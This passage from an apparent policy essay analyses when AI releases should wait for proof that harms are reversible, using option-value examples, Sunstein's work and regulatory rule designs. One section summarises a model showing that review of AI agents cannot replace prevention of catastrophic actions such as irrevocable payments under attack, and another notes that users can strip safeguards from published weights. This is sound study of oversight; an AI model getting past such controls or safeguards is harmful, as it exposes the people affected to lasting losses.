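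|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −81 | 8 | Wait |
| 50% | −5 | 40 | Wait |
| 60% | 14 | 48 | Wait |
| 80% | 52 | 64 | Wait |
| 95% | 80.5 | 76 | Publish now |

Publishing now does more good than harm once *p* exceeds about 53%, but it is better than waiting only when *p* exceeds about 91%. When *p* is between those figures, a rule based only on whether the benefits outweigh the risks would allow publication too early.

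*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) compares two ways economists measure the advantage of waiting. The quasi-option value is what the information is worth to a developer that has already decided to wait, which is 22 at 80%. Waiting also forfeits benefits worth 10, so the right to postpone has a net value of 12. This net value corresponds to the option value that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed for business investments.

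The example assumes that the test is perfect, the harm can happen only once, the chance of harm stays at 10%, and nobody else publishes a similar model during the year. It also assumes that the decision-maker cares only about the average outcome and counts everyone's losses. Some of these assumptions matter a great deal. If the test wrongly passes one useless remedy in five, the value of waiting with a 50% chance of a working remedy falls from 40 to 29. If a rival will publish an equally dangerous model next month, waiting may not prevent the harm at all.

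The assumption about counting everyone's losses is the least realistic. Suppose the developer receives all the benefits but bears only a tenth of the harm. To the developer, publishing now is worth 89.5 and waiting is worth 79.5. It would publish next year even if the remedy had failed, so it has no reason to pay for the test.

With the same figures, a fixed rule that forbids publication whatever the test shows forgoes the expected gain of 40. A rule that relies on the developer's forecast can do slightly worse. If the developer claims a 95% chance when the true chance is 50%, it publishes at once, and the expected result is −5 instead of 40.

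### Losses on both sides

Waiting can cause irreversible losses too. In the example, the 10 units lost to delay might include patients who died of a disease that the model would have helped cure. Sunstein makes the same point about climate policy. Cutting emissions requires investments that companies can't recover, and it may increase reliance on nuclear power, which has its own dangers. He speaks of "irreversibilities, not irreversibility", and says the right choice depends on how likely and how large the losses are on each side.

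Sunstein also discusses an argument for leaving problems to later generations, who will probably be richer and know more. An AI developer could similarly argue that engineers in 2040 will repair harms that nobody can repair now. Sunstein replies that waiting can also leave later generations with fewer options. They might have better medicine and still be unable to recall model weights published in 2026.

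Option value is one of Sunstein's two conceptions of irreversible harm. The other concerns qualitatively distinctive things, such as a species or a wild river, that neither money nor a substitute can really replace. He thinks option value fits climate change best and distinctiveness fits extinction best. Being distinctive doesn't make something infinitely valuable, since people routinely pay limited amounts to protect such things. But distinctiveness gives no figure for how much to pay, whereas economists can at least try to calculate an "irreversibility premium" based on option value.

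Better remedies affect the two conceptions differently. In the example, the premium disappears once everyone is certain that the remedy works, because learning then has no value. For a distinctive loss, a remedy helps only if it returns the thing itself. Software that convincingly imitated a dead language would not restore the only recordings of its last speakers. A regulator could therefore loosen the threshold for destroyed substations as replacements became faster, while keeping the threshold for deaths and unique works unchanged. Article 7 of the AI Act already makes a similar distinction and applies a fixed criterion to harm to health, safety and fundamental rights.

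### Whether review and repair can replace prevention

Nagaraj and Lee prove that, under certain assumptions, no amount of spending on review and repair can replace prevention when harm remains irreversible. Their paper, dated August 2026, is preliminary.

The model divides the losses from one session with an AI agent into a recoverable part and a catastrophic part, such as the loss from an irrevocable payment. The company has three controls, which are review, repair and prevention. Review and repair shrink the recoverable part towards zero as the company spends more on them, but they don't affect the catastrophic part. Prevention makes a share *c* of the catastrophic actions impossible, for example by denying the agent permission to make irrevocable payments, and this multiplies the catastrophic part by 1 − *c*.

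The company must keep its expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions, below $2,500. In the worst attack scenario considered, catastrophes happen in about 0.59% of sessions, and each costs at least $50,000. Out of 10,000 sessions, the worst 1% is 100 sessions, and about 59 of those contain a catastrophe. The average loss across the 100 is therefore at least 0.59 × $50,000, or roughly $30,000, even if review and repair have removed every other loss. In general, without prevention,

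expected shortfall ≥ θ × min(1, *p*/(1 − τ))

where θ is the smallest cost of a catastrophe, *p* is its probability in the worst scenario and τ is 0.99 here. A company can check this before it builds anything. In the worked solution, the cheapest acceptable mix prevents about 99% of catastrophic actions, although a unit of prevention costs four times as much as a unit of review.

The proof also assumes that losses add up in a simple way and that the list of attack scenarios is finite. Its most important assumption is that review cannot stop a catastrophic action, which is close to assuming the conclusion, as Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge. If review can block such an action with probability *q*, the minimum loss is multiplied by 1 − *q* and review can partly replace prevention. The simulated catastrophic loss in the worst 1% of sessions averages about $148,000, so review would have to block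 more than 98% of catastrophic actions to meet the $2,500 limit. A reviewer who stops a payment before it leaves the bank is also preventing harm, so the practical division is between controls that work before the harm and those that work afterwards.

People on either side of the dispute can accept the theorem because it does not settle which harms are irreversible. If banks found a way to recover payments that are irrevocable today, those losses would move into the recoverable part and repair could deal with them. The theorem does count against the argument that a developer may relax prevention of a lasting harm because its monitoring has improved. Even good monitoring can leave many failures when people use a system often. In one of the simulations, review alone left a catastrophe in about one session in 1,500, or about 660 a year in a service with a million sessions a year.

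### Four mixed designs

A rule can combine fixed and technology-relative parts. The table shows how four rule designs apply to the same invented history. Each rule treats the loss of a substation as irreversible if replacing it takes more than a year.

In 2026 replacing a substation takes two years. In 2028 a manufacturer announces a modular substation that it expects to install in ten weeks. In 2030 independent engineers watch it install one in ten weeks at a disused site. By 2033 the manufacturer has closed and nobody else makes the modules.

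| Design | 2026 | 2028, remedy promised | 2030, remedy demonstrated | 2033, remedy gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated baseline of 2026 | Irreversible | Irreversible | Irreversible | Irreversible |
| List from 2026, with a review every five years | Irreversible | Irreversible | Irreversible | Reversible |
| Presumption of irreversibility, with proof that expires after two years | Irreversible | Irreversible | Reversible | Irreversible |
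| Time limit alone | Irreversible | Depends on whose forecast counts | Reversible | Irreversible |

The dated baseline resembles OpenAI's use of 2021 to judge attackers' tools. Its advantage is that nobody can weaken it gradually. Sunstein calls this "precommitment value", meaning that people sometimes gain by giving up flexibility, and a regulator might do so to resist lobbying or short-sightedness. The drawback is that in 2030 developers must guard against the loss of a substation as if replacing it still took two years. A regulator would choose the year, and assessors would rely on that year's delivery times, prices and recovery reports. That evidence gets harder to use as the people who worked with the equipment retire, and it doesn't cover systems built later.

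With a reviewed list, the regulator or a standards body updates the list at set dates, using evidence from utilities, manufacturers and developers. Everyone can plan between reviews, but the list can be too strict, as it is in 2030 in the table, or too lenient, as it is in 2033. The 2033 error occurs because the 2031 review removed the entry while the manufacturer was still in business. Reviews can also run late, as the Commission's guidance on incident reporting did. The regulator could limit the damage by keeping every entry until a review removes it, and by holding an extra review when a remedy disappears.

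Under a rebuttable presumption, harm counts as irreversible until someone demonstrates a remedy. The developer would usually pay for the test, independent evaluators would observe it, and the regulator would decide whether it was good enough. This design gives the best answers in the table, but only because the remedy was easy to test. A regulator who saw one substation installed at a disused site would learn little about replacing nine after a coordinated attack. For harms whose remedies nobody can test, such as an engineered pandemic, the presumption would work much like a permanent ban. Small developers might also be unable to pay for tests that large ones could easily afford.

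A time limit alone resembles the 21-day rule for eye damage, except that repair by people counts. The company would first estimate the repair time, and the regulator could check the estimate against supply contracts, stocks of parts and repair drills. The rule is short and adapts automatically as remedies improve, but one limit can't suit every harm, and the rule doesn't specify how certain the estimate must be. In 2028 a developer could cite the manufacturer's estimate of ten weeks, while a cautious engineer would still say two years. A company also has a reason to estimate eleven months instead of thirteen to stay within the limit.

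### Who has to prove that a remedy works

For years, some US federal appeals courts presumed irreparable damage when an agency had not properly studied a project's environmental effects. The Supreme Court rejected that presumption in 1987 and told judges to weigh the harms on both sides, though it added that environmental injury is often permanent or long-lasting. Sunstein notes that the appeals courts had already made an exception for cases where an injunction would itself do irreparable damage. For example, closing a logging road could stop foresters from removing diseased trees and let the infection spread. A presumption for AI would need a similar exception for delays that cause deaths.

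Sunstein also describes an argument by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, that a study that arrives late may have little effect on a decision because officials are less likely to abandon a project that is nearly complete. A developer is similarly less likely to withdraw a model after selling access to it, which is a good reason to require proof of a remedy before release.

The developer is the natural party to bear the burden of proof because it benefits from the release and can usually pay for the test. In the example, it also had no reason of its own to find out whether the remedy worked. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to set risk thresholds, which suggests that regulators should also decide what counts as proof. They would need technical help because, according to Ziosi and colleagues, there is no stable scientific consensus on managing the risks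 of frontier AI. Sometimes even experts cannot tell whether a remedy has worked. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) allows that a loss may be irreparable because outsiders can never know whether the repair was enough.

How much proof a regulator requires that a remedy works should depend on what happens if it fails. In the worked example, publication after the test gains 80 if the remedy works and loses 110 if it doesn't. A regulator that expects to learn nothing more should therefore allow publication if it is more than 58% confident in the remedy. If the unrepaired harm is 20,000 instead of 2,000, publication loses 1,910 when the remedy fails, and the regulator needs to be 96% confident.

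Nobody is likely to reach 96% confidence in a remedy for a kind of attack that has never happened. The developer could try to reduce the chance of harm instead. If safeguards lowered it from 10% to 0.4%, publication would be worth 10 even if the harm were 20,000 and no remedy worked. The developer would then have to prove that the safeguards hold instead of proving that the harm can be repaired. This is difficult for published weights because users can try to remove the safeguards.
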